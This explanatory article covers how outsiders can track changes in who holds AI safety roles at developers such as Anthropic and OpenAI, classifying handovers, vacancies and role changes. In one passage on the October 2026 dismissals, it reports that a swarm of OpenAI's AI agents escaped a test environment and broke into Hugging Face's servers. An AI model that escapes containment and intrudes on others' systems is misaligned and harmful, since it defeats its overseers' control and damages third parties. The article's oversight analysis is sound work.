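# Public disclosure and outside tracking of changes in who holds AI safety roles

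## What AI safety roles are and why it matters who holds them

AI safety roles are jobs and committee seats at companies developing advanced AI that carry a defined duty concerning the most severe risks from the company's models. Some are part of the company's structure, such as seats on a board committee. Others come from a safety framework, a document a developer publishes to explain how it assesses and manages severe risks from its most capable models, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or people losing the ability to control a model. The role-holder is whoever occupies the role on a given date, and a role can continue after its holder changes.

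Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first safety framework in September 2023. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a 2026 post for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have since adopted similar ones. Each developer writes its own framework and can change it, and Anthropic calls its framework voluntary. Legislators in California, New York and the European Union have since drawn on these documents for binding rules. To meet such rules, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, now also publishes the *Frontier Governance Framework*. When it released this document in May, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its older Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of how it handles the most serious risks.

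It matters who applies a safety framework because its rules are not exact, as developers admit. Anthropic concedes in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, in force since July 8, 2026, that it cannot yet specify in much detail which tests will settle whether a model has passed a risk threshold. One threshold concerns AI that automates AI research. A model can cross it in two ways, one of which is that AI capabilities progress at double their earlier rate and automation plausibly explains much of the doubling. Anthropic reworded this in July, partly to clarify that the threshold does not count as crossed if progress is merely steady but would have slowed without AI tools. It adds that the threshold has been hard to define precisely.

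Someone has to weigh messy evidence of this kind and decide what it shows. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework likewise describes a finding that a model has or has not reached a threshold as "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". This need for judgment is the main reason developers use these documents to assign responsibilities to people as well as to set out tests. Someone also has to find the staff and money for the work, and hear complaints from colleagues who think the company has broken its own rules.

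### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer

Anthropic committed to appointing a Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) in the first version of its policy and has kept the post in every version since. In version 3.4 the RSO is a designated member of staff who is responsible for implementing the policy. Anthropic lists six duties, and notes that the list is not exhaustive:

1. proposing updates to the policy as needed;
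2. approving relevant decisions to develop or deploy models, in light of the company's risk assessments;
3. reviewing major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, for consistency with the policy;
4. overseeing how the company carries out the policy, including whether the work has enough resources;
5. receiving and addressing reports that someone may have breached the policy;
6. making judgement calls on what the policy means and how it applies.

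This is an unusual amount of responsibility for one person, who helps write the rules, interprets them, approves decisions under them and hears complaints about breaches.

The approval duty is the most important. It centres on the Risk Report, a public account of the dangers of Anthropic's models that the company promises to publish every three to six months. Anthropic's specialists assess the risks and draft the report, which colleagues and usually some trusted outsiders then criticise. The report and the internal feedback go to the chief executive and the RSO, who make "the ultimate determination regarding the adequacy of the risk assessment" and of any resulting plans to develop or deploy models. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects part of the board, only after deciding.

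As an exception, the board and the trust must explicitly approve the report themselves if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add relatively little risk because other developers' models already impose similar risks.

The RSO's other powers are also limited. The chief executive and the RSO propose changes to the policy, but the board approves them in consultation with the trust. Staff can report a breach to at least one executive who does not answer to the RSO, and a complaint about the RSO's conduct must reach a member of the board. Anthropic promises a full outside review when a Risk Report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and the public version omits too much for readers to judge its conclusions. The clause seems to let the RSO decide alone that a report omits too much, and to give the chief executive, the board and the trust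 the same power.

### Who advises and who decides at OpenAI

OpenAI spreads comparable duties over more posts. The Head of Preparedness leads the technical strategy and execution of the Preparedness Framework. In its job listing, *Head of Preparedness*, OpenAI calls this person the "directly responsible leader" for capability evaluations, threat models (accounts of how a harm could come about) and mitigations. The post is part of the Safety Systems organisation (SiliconANGLE, 2025), which the head of safety systems ran until July 2026. That month, OpenAI began merging safety and research under a new vice-president, according to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026).

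OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) is a committee of staff from across the company. It reviews the evidence on each deployment the framework covers and recommends what to do. The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) is a board committee whose members can review decisions and demand reports from management.

None of these people decides whether to release a model. The preparedness staff supply evidence and the SAG advises, but OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives the decision to "OpenAI Leadership", meaning the chief executive or a person the chief executive designates. Leadership accepts or refuses the remaining risk and appoints the SAG's members and chair. It may also decide without the SAG's participation, and OpenAI states that the group has no ability to "filibuster". The board can reverse a decision afterwards.

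Anthropic's RSO therefore shares the decision with the chief executive, a power that OpenAI's framework gives to none of its safety posts. Knowing who chairs the SAG is still useful, but less so than knowing who the RSO is, because the chair only advises the person who decides. If OpenAI's chief executive ever hands the decision to a designee, that person's name would matter more than any other on the list.

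The titles can also mislead. "Head of Preparedness" suggests a central role in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, but the framework's appendix on decision-making doesn't mention the post. It says the Safety Advisory Group works "in partnership with the safety organization leader", presumably the head of safety systems. The job advertisement is a better source on what the Head of Preparedness does.

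### Whether a role exists, who holds it, and whether the public knows

People often run these questions together, and the answers can come apart.

A published framework can show whether a role exists. Anthropic's policy commits the company to maintaining the position of RSO but does not name the person who holds it. On its web page for the policy, Anthropic (2026) keeps past versions, many with the changes marked, and explains what it changed and why. There have been nine versions in under three years. This is a good record of changes to the text, but a new RSO could take over without any such change.

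Reorganisations make it harder to tell whether a role still exists. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Settling that dispute would not show whether somebody still had the duties of Head of Preparedness, since a company can break up a team and keep the post, or keep the team and drop the post.

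A company can have a safety role without it being clear who holds it. In December 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced on X that the company was hiring a Head of Preparedness, at $555,000 a year plus equity according to Fortune (2025). The role existed, but the advertisement does not prove that it was vacant, because a colleague may have covered the duties during the search.

In April 2025, the public did not know who served on the SAG, the group that advises OpenAI on whether its models are safe to release. OpenAI had published a new version of its framework without naming the group's members. *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly* reports that a spokesperson then identified the group's leader and said this person had already held the role for two months. OpenAI answered when asked, so it would be wrong to call this concealment, but during those two months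 a reader of its published framework could not have named the group's leader.

### What an outsider can do with a name

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that the risks of AI depend heavily on the choices of the people who build it and the societies that govern it. If that is right, it is reasonable to want to know who makes those choices. As Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei is one of the two people who sign off its Risk Reports.

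Knowing who holds a role helps outsiders judge whether that person is competent. Both companies ask role-holders for technical judgement on questions with no agreed method, and a person's published work and career are almost the only evidence of that judgement available to outsiders, though role-holders sometimes provide more. In September 2026 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit and its SSC. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that there was a meaningful risk of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term, and that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce it to an acceptable level. Readers can now compare the committee's later conduct with that statement. Christiano also asks the world to judge AI developers by externally verifiable behaviour and results, which is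 a fair reason not to read too much into any appointment, including his.

Conflicts of interest are harder to assess than competence, and knowing who holds a role is only the first step. Anthropic has a strict test for the outside reviewers of its Risk Reports. The reviewing organisation may have no financial interest in Anthropic. The individual reviewers, and everyone above them in their reporting chain, may have no financial interest either, and no family relationship, romantic relationship or shared home with anyone at the company. An RSO could not pass this test, because the RSO is an employee. But an RSO who also runs the team whose model is awaiting approval has a worse conflict than one who does not, and outsiders cannot ask whether this is the case without knowing who the RSO is.

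Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's restructuring, stresses that OpenAI's directors must consider only the company's mission when they make safety and security decisions. OpenAI accepted this duty in its agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Outsiders can hardly begin to check whether directors meet it unless they know which directors make those decisions and what other interests they have.

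Knowing who holds safety roles also helps outsiders hold the right people to account. In October 2026, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just dismissed, wrote an open letter about their dismissal, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They addressed it to the SSC, the SAG and the Mission Advisory Council, on the ground that these bodies are responsible for overseeing safety at the company. People can write to a committee without knowing who its members are, but they need names to follow up on who read the letter, who disagreed, and who had a hand in the dismissals and should have stepped aside. Former employees also presumably have a better idea than strangers of who sits on an internal group.

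Publishing the name of whoever holds a role also lets outsiders notice when the role is vacant. Suppose Anthropic's RSO left and the company took four months to find another. One of the two people who must approve a Risk Report would be missing, and the policy's sections on approval and governance contain no rule on who stands in. The company may well have an internal arrangement, but the policy would read the same whether or not the role was filled, and readers could mistake one person's decision for the agreement of two.

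A developer could reasonably reply that accountability need not run through the public. Anthropic's board and trust receive the decisions of the chief executive and the RSO, staff have several channels for complaints, and about once a year a third party checks whether the company followed the policy's main procedures. Anthropic also lists privacy among its reasons for redacting Risk Reports. The privacy argument seems strong for an ordinary member of the SAG but rather weak for a senior officer who can approve or block a release. Outsiders also mostly have to take the internal checks on trust. Williams and Freund, who on balance came to favour the 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's policy, still object that its transparency measures rely largely on self-reporting. An officer's identity is one of the few facts in this area that outsiders could verify without access to the company's systems.

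Turnover alone does not show that safety has weakened. OpenAI built turnover into the SAG. Members serve one-year terms, the chair is supposed to rotate, and the company says it aims to bring in fresh perspectives while reappointing some people for continuity. A successor may also be better qualified or have more authority. *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* (Chen, 2026) also reports that OpenAI put research and safety under one executive. That change may have made the safety staff less independent or moved them closer to the decisions that matter, and outsiders cannot tell which from the news of a departure.

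Commitments can also weaken without a change of personnel. In the February 2026 rewrite, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place, which was the first thing about the rewrite that alarmed Williams and Freund. People could find this change without knowing the RSO's name, because Anthropic had both versions on its website.

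## Deciding what counts as a change in a safety role

News about AI safety staff is usually about a person who has resigned, joined a rival company or lost a job. To find out whether a safety role has changed, a reader has to establish which duty, under which document, passed from whom to whom, and when. If nobody can identify the duty and the document, the news may still matter a great deal, but it doesn't show a change in a safety role.

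A duty is something a person must do or has the power to decide, such as approving a Risk Report at Anthropic. "Leads safety work" is too vague to count, because it could describe a company director or the manager of a small research team.

The document needs to be named because a developer can have more than one. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework is based on legal requirements such as SB 53, California's transparency law for frontier AI, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Its Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond those requirements. A duty that appears only in the Preparedness Framework could therefore pass to someone else without making anything in the Frontier Governance Framework inaccurate.

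Duties can also change between versions of a framework. In the 2023 beta of the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI told its Preparedness team to run safety drills and to coordinate third-party auditing with another team, Trustworthy AI. In the 2025 version, OpenAI has the SAG oversee the framework and recommend safeguards. Anyone applying a duty from the 2023 text to a 2026 departure has to check first that the 2025 version kept it.

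Under "from whom to whom", the new holder is "unknown" if the company hasn't announced a successor. "Nobody" would mean the role is vacant, and that claim needs its own evidence. The date is the day the duty moved, which can be well before or after the day the news came out.

### Change of holder, vacancy and change of role

Suppose an imaginary developer, Norfield, has a safety framework under which a Model Risk Officer must approve every release. Hill holds the post.

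A change of holder happens when one person replaces another while the role and its duties stay the same. On March 1 Hill hands over to Dunn, who has the same powers and, like Hill, reports to the chief executive. Norfield doesn't have to alter its framework, which names the post, not the person.

A vacancy is a period in which a safety role exists and nobody holds it. Hill leaves on March 1 and Dunn starts on June 1, so for three months the framework requires an officer's approval and there is no officer to give it. If Norfield formally appoints a deputy as acting officer for those months, the role changes holder twice and is never vacant. If colleagues informally share Hill's work instead, the case is harder to classify, and it helps to know whether any of them could have refused a release.

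A change of role happens when the company abolishes, merges or splits a role, or changes its duties or reporting line. For example, Hill keeps the same title and office at Norfield, but from March 1 the head of product approves releases and Hill only advises. Although nobody has joined or left the company, the power to stop a release now belongs to someone who is also responsible for shipping the product.

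These can follow one another. Hill might resign, the post might stay empty for a month, and Norfield might then divide the work between two managers. The vacancy and the later change of role are worth recording separately because a legal rule could apply to only one of them. A rule about changes to a framework's text might well cover the new division of duties, but it would probably not cover the vacancy, because the text stayed the same during that month.

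### Departures with no known transfer of duty

Mrinank Sharma, who had led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, resigned in February 2026 with a public letter warning that "the world is in peril". Tech Brew's *One exit after another* called Sharma a "safety lead" in its summary and a senior safety researcher further down. Anthropic told CNN that Sharma was neither the head of safety nor in charge of the company's broader safeguards.

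Anthropic had an obvious interest in making the departure sound small, but its correction is specific and nothing in either article contradicts it. Under Anthropic's policy, the staff post with powers over releases is the RSO, and neither CNN nor Tech Brew suggests that Sharma held it. On this evidence, no framework duty changed hands. Anthropic may have relied on the team's research when it assessed its models, and losing the team's head could then have set that work back, but this would be a loss of expertise, not a change in a safety role. The date of the change is also slightly uncertain, because Tech Brew dates the letter to a Monday and CNN to the Tuesday, and neither gives Sharma's last day at work.

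Tech Brew then made the error of counting every resignation as a loss of oversight. It concluded from that week's departures that "key people tasked with keeping AI safe" were leaving over ethical concerns. Its main examples were Sharma, two xAI co-founders who posted friendly farewells, and an OpenAI research scientist who objected to advertising in ChatGPT. The article doesn't connect any of the four with a duty under a safety framework, or indicate that the co-founders worked on safety at all.

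That same week, the technology newsletter Platformer reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Mission Alignment team. OpenAI had created the seven-person team in 2024 to promote the company's goal that artificial general intelligence (a hypothetical AI capable of human-level thought) should benefit all of humanity. The team's head, Joshua Achiam, told Platformer that the team's research was "wrapping up" and took the new title of chief futurist. By August, Achiam had also left, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026).

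The end of OpenAI's Mission Alignment team may show that the company's priorities had shifted, but it doesn't show that anyone lost a power over severe risks. A careless record would still count the team, its head, and then a chief futurist as three losses. Promoting a company's mission is a much looser task than judging whether the safeguards on a particular model are good enough, which OpenAI's framework leaves to the company's leadership. The Next Web seems to draw a similar line. It counts the preparedness team as the third safety structure OpenAI has taken apart, after superalignment and AGI readiness, and doesn't list Mission Alignment.

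Andrea Vallone, a policy research lead at OpenAI, moved to Anthropic. Recording a move between developers as a loss for one and a gain for the other requires separate evidence for each entry. OpenAI's framework doesn't give its release decisions to a policy research lead, and an employee doesn't acquire a duty under Anthropic's policy merely by joining the company.

OpenAI's head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, left in August 2026. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI's head of ethics just quit* (2026), which drew on the Financial Times, called Bakalar the latest in a string of safety leaders to leave. However, ethics work at an AI company can include fairness, privacy and many other subjects that have little to do with catastrophic risk. No public evidence shows that the post carried a duty under the Preparedness Framework.

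The framework doesn't name the company leaders who sit on the SAG, and both a head of ethics and Achiam could plausibly have been among them. The right entry for both is therefore "no known duty", which is a weaker claim than "no duty", and anyone who copies the record should keep the word "known".

#### The dismissals and the resignation of October 2026

OpenAI's dismissal of Korbak, Wang and Balesni is a closer case, because two of the three researchers did work connected with outside scrutiny. In July OpenAI had revealed that a swarm of its AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The company brought in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate. Korbak was the technical contact for METR and Redwood Research, another outside group, according to *OpenAI安全团队持续地震！负责人离职，三名员工因泄密被开* (程, 2026), an article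 in the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI. ABC News reports in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) that Balesni worked on OpenAI's commitments to preserve people's ability to monitor advanced AI.

The two sides disagree about why OpenAI dismissed the three researchers. In CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (October 1, 2026), an OpenAI spokesperson accuses them of mishandling sensitive information outside company procedures. OpenAI later added that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Korbak wrote that the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

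The test can be applied without settling that dispute. Some work certainly moved or stopped, since Korbak no longer speaks to METR for OpenAI. But dealing with an outside evaluator supports the framework's decisions, and the formal powers under the framework belong to the SAG, the leadership and the SSC. The three researchers also addressed their open letter to the SAG and the SSC, which suggests they sat on neither. So there is no known transfer of a framework duty. The date is fairly firm, because CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) quotes an October 9 post by OpenAI that places the dismissals in the previous week.

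David Robinson's resignation became public at about the same time, and the press gave him different titles. Simon (2026), in *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*, used "safety lead". Sputnik's *OpenAI Safety Head David Robinson Resigns* (2026) called him "safety head" in the headline but described him in the text as the head of a transparency team. A news flash from the Chinese business outlet 钛媒体, *OpenAI安全系统团队负责人离职*, described him as head of the whole Safety Systems team.

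That last title would have changed the test's result, because OpenAI's framework presumably does include the head of safety systems. The person in that role had in fact left in July.

Robinson's job was to lead transparency work on the safety team, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026). He and his team wrote system cards, the long documents OpenAI publishes with its major models explaining how it trained and tested them, what they can do in dangerous fields such as biology and hacking, and what risks remain after safeguards. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) credits him with the reports for 12 launches during three and a half years at the company.

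Robinson was also the main drafter of the second version of the Preparedness Framework, according to 程. This case is a good test of the definitions because the same work can count at one developer and not at another. Anthropic's policy makes proposing updates one of the RSO's duties, so giving that task to someone else would move a framework duty. At OpenAI, the SAG oversees the framework, and drafting the framework doesn't give the drafter any power under it. The likely answer for Robinson is again "no known duty", though it remains uncertain who belongs to the SAG.

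程 also noted on October 3 that OpenAI hadn't announced a successor. A tracker should record the successor as unknown. The lack of an announcement isn't enough to show that the work had lapsed, especially since Robinson had a team and had recently been recruiting an editor for it.

All this may seem too legalistic, since a warning from someone who spent years describing a company's safety work to the public is surely worth more than news that a committee has a new chair. Robinson, who had described OpenAI's safety work in this way, wrote in The Atlantic that the company was not taking the care he thought necessary as it "sprints from one launch to the next". He argued that AI companies should learn from nuclear power plants and have layers of backup so that a single human mistake cannot cause a disaster. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*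 that OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its monitoring.

That is a fair point about importance, but Robinson's essay is still testimony about how OpenAI behaves, and readers can weigh it without pretending he could block a release. Overstating a person's role also gives the developer an easy reply. Anthropic could answer the reports about Sharma by correcting the title, without discussing the warning.

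### Transfers of duty in which nobody left

The opposite error is to miss a transfer because no one resigned. OpenAI's preparedness work is a recent example. Whether the company disbanded its preparedness team is disputed, but the accounts agree on much of what changed. According to The Next Web, the Financial Times reported that senior staff in existing teams had taken over areas such as biological and cyber risk. In its denial, OpenAI described a similar arrangement, in which research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. Nobody appears to have lost a job, and the person who had run the team stayed at OpenAI in a narrower role.

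On the definitions above this looks like a change of role, because a duty that one team held was split by subject. The entry would read roughly as follows:

- **Duty:** assessing catastrophic risks from OpenAI's models.
- **Document:** probably the Preparedness Framework.
- **From and to:** from the preparedness team to several research leaders, whom OpenAI's statement doesn't name, under Jain.
- **Date:** the end of July 2026, according to the Financial Times.

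The document is the weak part of this entry. The 2023 beta gave the Preparedness team its own tasks, so moving them would plainly have been a change under the framework. Under the 2025 version, moving them may only change how OpenAI arranges the staff who supply evidence to the SAG, which OpenAI could do without editing the framework.

Whether the change weakened oversight is a separate question. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it would bring "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development", CTech reported. The Next Web adds that warnings sent to a central risk team can be filed and forgotten, and that specialists who sit with the engineers may have more influence. But no single team now has a full view of the risks, and the specialists work inside the teams that ship the product. The Next Web also reports that OpenAI slowed its next model in early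 August because the model's cyber capabilities had reached a critical threshold, and that the company hasn't said who made that decision. Outsiders would learn more about who is now responsible from that information than from any description of the teams.

Jain's title alone doesn't show whether the role changed or only its holder. Chen reported in July that a joint post would replace the head of safety post, but a month later OpenAI was again referring to a "head of safety". Someone who matched titles would record only a change of holder. If Jain has different duties from the last person with a similar title, or reports to someone different, the role has changed too.

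In an older example, *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board* (Morris, 2024) reported that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, left its Safety and Security Committee in September 2024. He remained chief executive, so a list of people leaving OpenAI would not show that he had given up a safety role. The committee also became an independent board body with greater powers. These changes need separate entries because one concerns who held a seat and the other concerns the committee's role. OpenAI announced both, but *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly* reports that a spokesperson declined to comment when a journalist later asked about Altman's exit from the committee.

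People can also gain a safety role without anyone giving one up. When Paul Christiano joined the SSC in September 2026, the OpenAI Foundation announced that he would work alongside its chair, Zico Kolter, and would be a non-voting observer on the board of OpenAI's business. The announcement presents this as an addition and mentions no predecessor. It doesn't fit neatly into any of the three kinds of change, because Christiano apparently replaced nobody and a committee can add a member without having a vacancy. The simplest solution is to record a new seat with Christiano as its first holder, and to correct the entry if he turns out to have taken over someone else's.

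Trackers do better to start with the duties in each framework and the committees in each company's structure, and to check regularly who holds those duties and sits on those committees. A tracker who starts with people leaving a company will miss Christiano's appointment, Altman's exit from the committee and most of the preparedness reorganisation.

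## Checking what developers announce about their safety roles

Developers publish information about safety role-holders in at least seven kinds of place. Checking them in a fixed order helps because the first ones supply the exact titles to search for in the rest.

1. The text of the safety framework gives each role's title and duties. Anthropic deals with SB 53 in a separate document, which needs checking too.
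2. The change log, if the developer keeps one, should show when it altered a role's duties.
3. News posts are the likeliest place to find a name. They need reading to the end, for reasons that Anthropic's case makes plain.
4. System cards and risk reports come out when someone has just used a role's powers, so a name in one of them confirms who held the role at about that date.
5. Leadership pages show who is in post today but rarely since when. It is worth saving a dated copy at each visit.
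6. Job listings describe what a company wants a person to do, and sometimes whom that person would report to.
7. Executives' posts on social media and personal websites come last because they are hard to search thoroughly, though news sometimes appears there first.

A tracker who finds a name in one place should still check the others, which may give a newer name. The record should show the date of the statement beside the name.

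### The succession Anthropic announced in October 2024

Anthropic has publicly announced one change of Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member who approves Risk Reports together with the chief executive. In *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, published on October 15, 2024, Anthropic said that Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer, would take over from Sam McCandlish, also a co-founder and then chief technology officer. McCandlish had held the role "over the last year", so his term began at roughly the start of the policy in September 2023.

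This was good disclosure in most respects. Anthropic named both people, credited McCandlish with the policy's initial implementation and explained that he would concentrate on his other job. It gave no date for the handover, so the exact disclosure lag is unknown, but its statement that Kaplan "will serve" suggests that it announced the change at about the time it happened or slightly before.

The news was also easy to miss. Neither the title nor the opening paragraphs mention it. It comes near the end, in a sentence beginning "Additionally", between Anthropic's hopes for future policy and a list of teams that were hiring. A reader who wanted only the new risk thresholds would have stopped reading long before reaching it.

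The role itself changed on the same day. Anthropic records in the change log at the back of its current policy that version 2.0, which took effect on October 15, 2024, expanded the RSO's duties. Kaplan therefore took on a larger job than the one McCandlish had started with. The log doesn't mention Kaplan or McCandlish, and the news post gives no specifics about the expanded duties, so a reader would have needed both to learn that the holder and the role had changed.

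In the same post, Anthropic advertised for a Head of Responsible Scaling to coordinate the many teams whose work is needed to comply with the policy. The title is easily confused with that of the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), who approves decisions. A press report or professional profile that calls somebody Anthropic's "head of responsible scaling" is therefore not evidence of a new RSO.

Version 2.0 also made the RSO's identity more important. Anthropic stopped fixing its tests in advance and instead required a case that each model was far enough from the danger thresholds. In a forum discussion titled *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, one critic objected that safeguards now depended on "the personal judgment of Dario Amodei and Jared Kaplan" rather than on the results of predefined tests. Anthropic explained that predefined tests can miss new risks or turn out too cautious,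 and that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one in advance. The new version also added internal critique and outside expert input, so the critic probably overstated how much depended on the two men. The critic could direct the objection at specific people because Anthropic had named them.

#### Why the policy log can't settle who is RSO

Anthropic promises on its web page for the policy to inform the public of "any developments", and it logs more there than changes of wording. In April 2026 it recorded that it had met two of its safety goals. In March it posted a revised procedure for staff to report breaches of the policy, and volunteered that it had released the procedure internally in February, about a month before making it public.

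This log would be a natural place to record a new RSO, and its entries up to May 2026 mention none. That doesn't show that Kaplan still held the post, because the entries for October 15, 2024 also omit the well-known handover from McCandlish to Kaplan.

Anthropic keeps much stricter records of other things. It promises in the policy to publish each new version by the day it takes effect, but it has no comparable deadline for announcing changes of personnel. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) archives safety goals that the company has finished or substantially altered. One entry covers a goal to build an internal method for finding ways around its biological and chemical weapons safeguards that works at least as well as the combined efforts of the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic gives the original wording, the target date (January 1, 2027), the completion date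 (October 6, 2026) and the date it removed the goal from the current list (October 19). A record of RSOs with start and end dates would be much shorter.

#### Who is RSO now

Jared Kaplan is probably still Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer as of December 2026. The strongest evidence is still the October 2024 announcement, which is more than two years old. Anthropic has issued seven versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy since then, and in the current one it commits to keeping the position but doesn't name who holds it.

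Two recent Anthropic documents are worth checking for a later confirmation. The *Risk Report* (2026), dated August, has a section on changes to governance and review, and the RSO's name there would be strong evidence. The *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed on October 26 to sell shares to the public, gives Dario and Daniela Amodei's positions on its opening pages and refers readers to a section on management.

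Companies usually arrange lists of executives by corporate title, so these lists may not show who holds a safety role. If a list named Kaplan as chief science officer but didn't mention the RSO, it would confirm that Kaplan was still at Anthropic, but the RSO duty could have passed to someone else, just as it passed from McCandlish, who remained chief technology officer.

### Anthropic's announcements of trustees and directors

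Anthropic treats appointments to the Long-Term Benefit Trust very differently. When Richard Fontaine, who runs the think tank Center for a New American Security, became a trustee in June 2025, Anthropic published a separate post with his career history and statements from him, the trust's chair and Anthropic's chief executive. It published a similar post on January 21, 2026, for Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice (Anthropic 2026). Later that year, Anthropic announced that Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve, had joined the trust.

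Anthropic also publishes posts about new directors. It devoted one to Chris Liddell, a former chief financial officer of Microsoft, and another to Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, whom the trust had appointed to the board.

Anthropic has also announced trustees' exits. In the post about Cuéllar, Anthropic reported that Kanika Bahl and Zachary Robinson had concluded their terms, and it included farewells from both. It didn't say when the terms ended. The headline is about Cuéllar, so anyone searching headlines for departures would miss these two.

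Readers can check these posts against each other. After the January changes, the trustees known from the announcements were Neil Buddy Shah (the chair), Fontaine and Cuéllar. In the post about Bernanke, Anthropic lists the same three as his colleagues. So it seems nobody left the trust unannounced between the two posts, unless someone joined and left in that time. This check is possible because Anthropic listed all the trustees instead of naming only the new one.

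Anthropic gives each trustee several hundred words, while the RSO, who approves Risk Reports, got one paragraph in a post about something else. Trustees normally hear about a Risk Report only after its approval, but their other powers could explain the difference. According to the share-sale filing, the trust generally elects and removes the directors who will together make up a majority of the board. Anthropic also presents the trustees as independent and without a financial stake, which gives it a reason to show who they are. And appointing a former central banker is better publicity than transferring a duty between two founders. None of these explanations implies that Anthropic wanted to keep the RSO's identity quiet, and in 2024 it clearly didn't.

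### OpenAI's two committees

OpenAI has been fairly open about its Safety and Security Committee. It announced the committee in May 2024 with nine members. Four were directors: Bret Taylor (the chair), Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Sam Altman. The other five were senior staff, including the heads of preparedness, safety systems and security. That summer OpenAI appointed two new directors, Paul Nakasone and Zico Kolter, and said in each announcement that the new director would join the committee.

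When OpenAI made the committee independent in September 2024, it published a new list with Kolter as chair and D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman as members. Seven of the original nine members were gone: Altman, Taylor and the five staff members. This counts as disclosure, and the lag was short. Journalists promptly reported Altman's exit. But readers had to compare the two lists to see who had left, even though OpenAI had explained who each new member was when they joined that summer.

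The OpenAI Foundation's September 2026 announcement names Kolter as the committee's chair and Paul Christiano as a new member. The membership of D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman was last confirmed in September 2024. They may well still be serving, but a careful record would show when each of the five was last confirmed, because an announcement about one member doesn't confirm that the others remain.

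Much less is public about the Safety Advisory Group, whose members OpenAI's framework doesn't name. In April 2025, a spokesperson told a reporter that Sandhini Agarwal, then two months into the role, led the group and that the term was one year.

That answer may be out of date, because a one-year term that began around February 2025 would have ended around February 2026. OpenAI can reappoint people, so Agarwal may have stayed on. The right entry for December 2026 is "chair unknown, last confirmed April 2025". The group apparently still exists, since the three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 addressed their open letter to it.

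### What five other developers put in their frameworks

The frameworks of Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and xAI differ mainly in how easily an outsider can tell from the text who holds a safety role. This comparison uses the versions published in 2025. New laws have since given all five companies reasons to revise their frameworks, so the entries need checking against the current texts before anyone relies on them.

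In its February 2025 framework, Google DeepMind assigned the review of its response to a dangerous capability to internal councils, which it named without listing their members. In a blog post that April about its approach to highly capable AI, the company identified Shane Legg, a co-founder, as the leader of its AGI Safety Council, and Lila Ibrahim and Helen King as co-chairs of its Responsibility and Safety Council. A search for who holds these roles should therefore extend beyond the framework.

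Under Amazon's framework, a report that a model had crossed a critical threshold was to go to the senior vice-president in charge of the model's development team, the chief security officer and legal counsel. Amazon named no individuals, but the first two posts are prominent and their holders are easy to look up. When Amazon announces a new head of its model division, a safety role probably changes hands as well, even if nobody mentions the framework, so a tracker who searched only for the word "safety" would miss the change.

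Microsoft assigned the final decision to the executive officers responsible for its AI governance programme, or their delegates. An outsider can reasonably guess who the officers are, but not who the delegates are. Meta referred only to senior decision-makers. xAI planned to have a "risk owner" for each main type of danger, but an outsider can't tell who the risk owners are unless xAI names them.

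When a developer assigns a duty to a well-known office, as Amazon did, the public learns nearly as much as if the developer had named the person, and the information stays accurate when someone new takes the office. But if the framework lets the officer delegate the task, the public may be wrong about who is doing it.

### Job listings and executives' posts

Job listings, such as OpenAI's for a Head of Preparedness, are better evidence about roles than about the people in them. When Anthropic advertised for a Head of Responsible Scaling in 2024, it showed that it wanted coordinating its Responsible Scaling Policy to be somebody's main job rather than one of a founder's many duties. A listing doesn't prove that a post is vacant, since the post may be new or the current holder may be staying until a replacement arrives. A listing's removal doesn't prove that anyone was hired, since companies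 also cancel searches.

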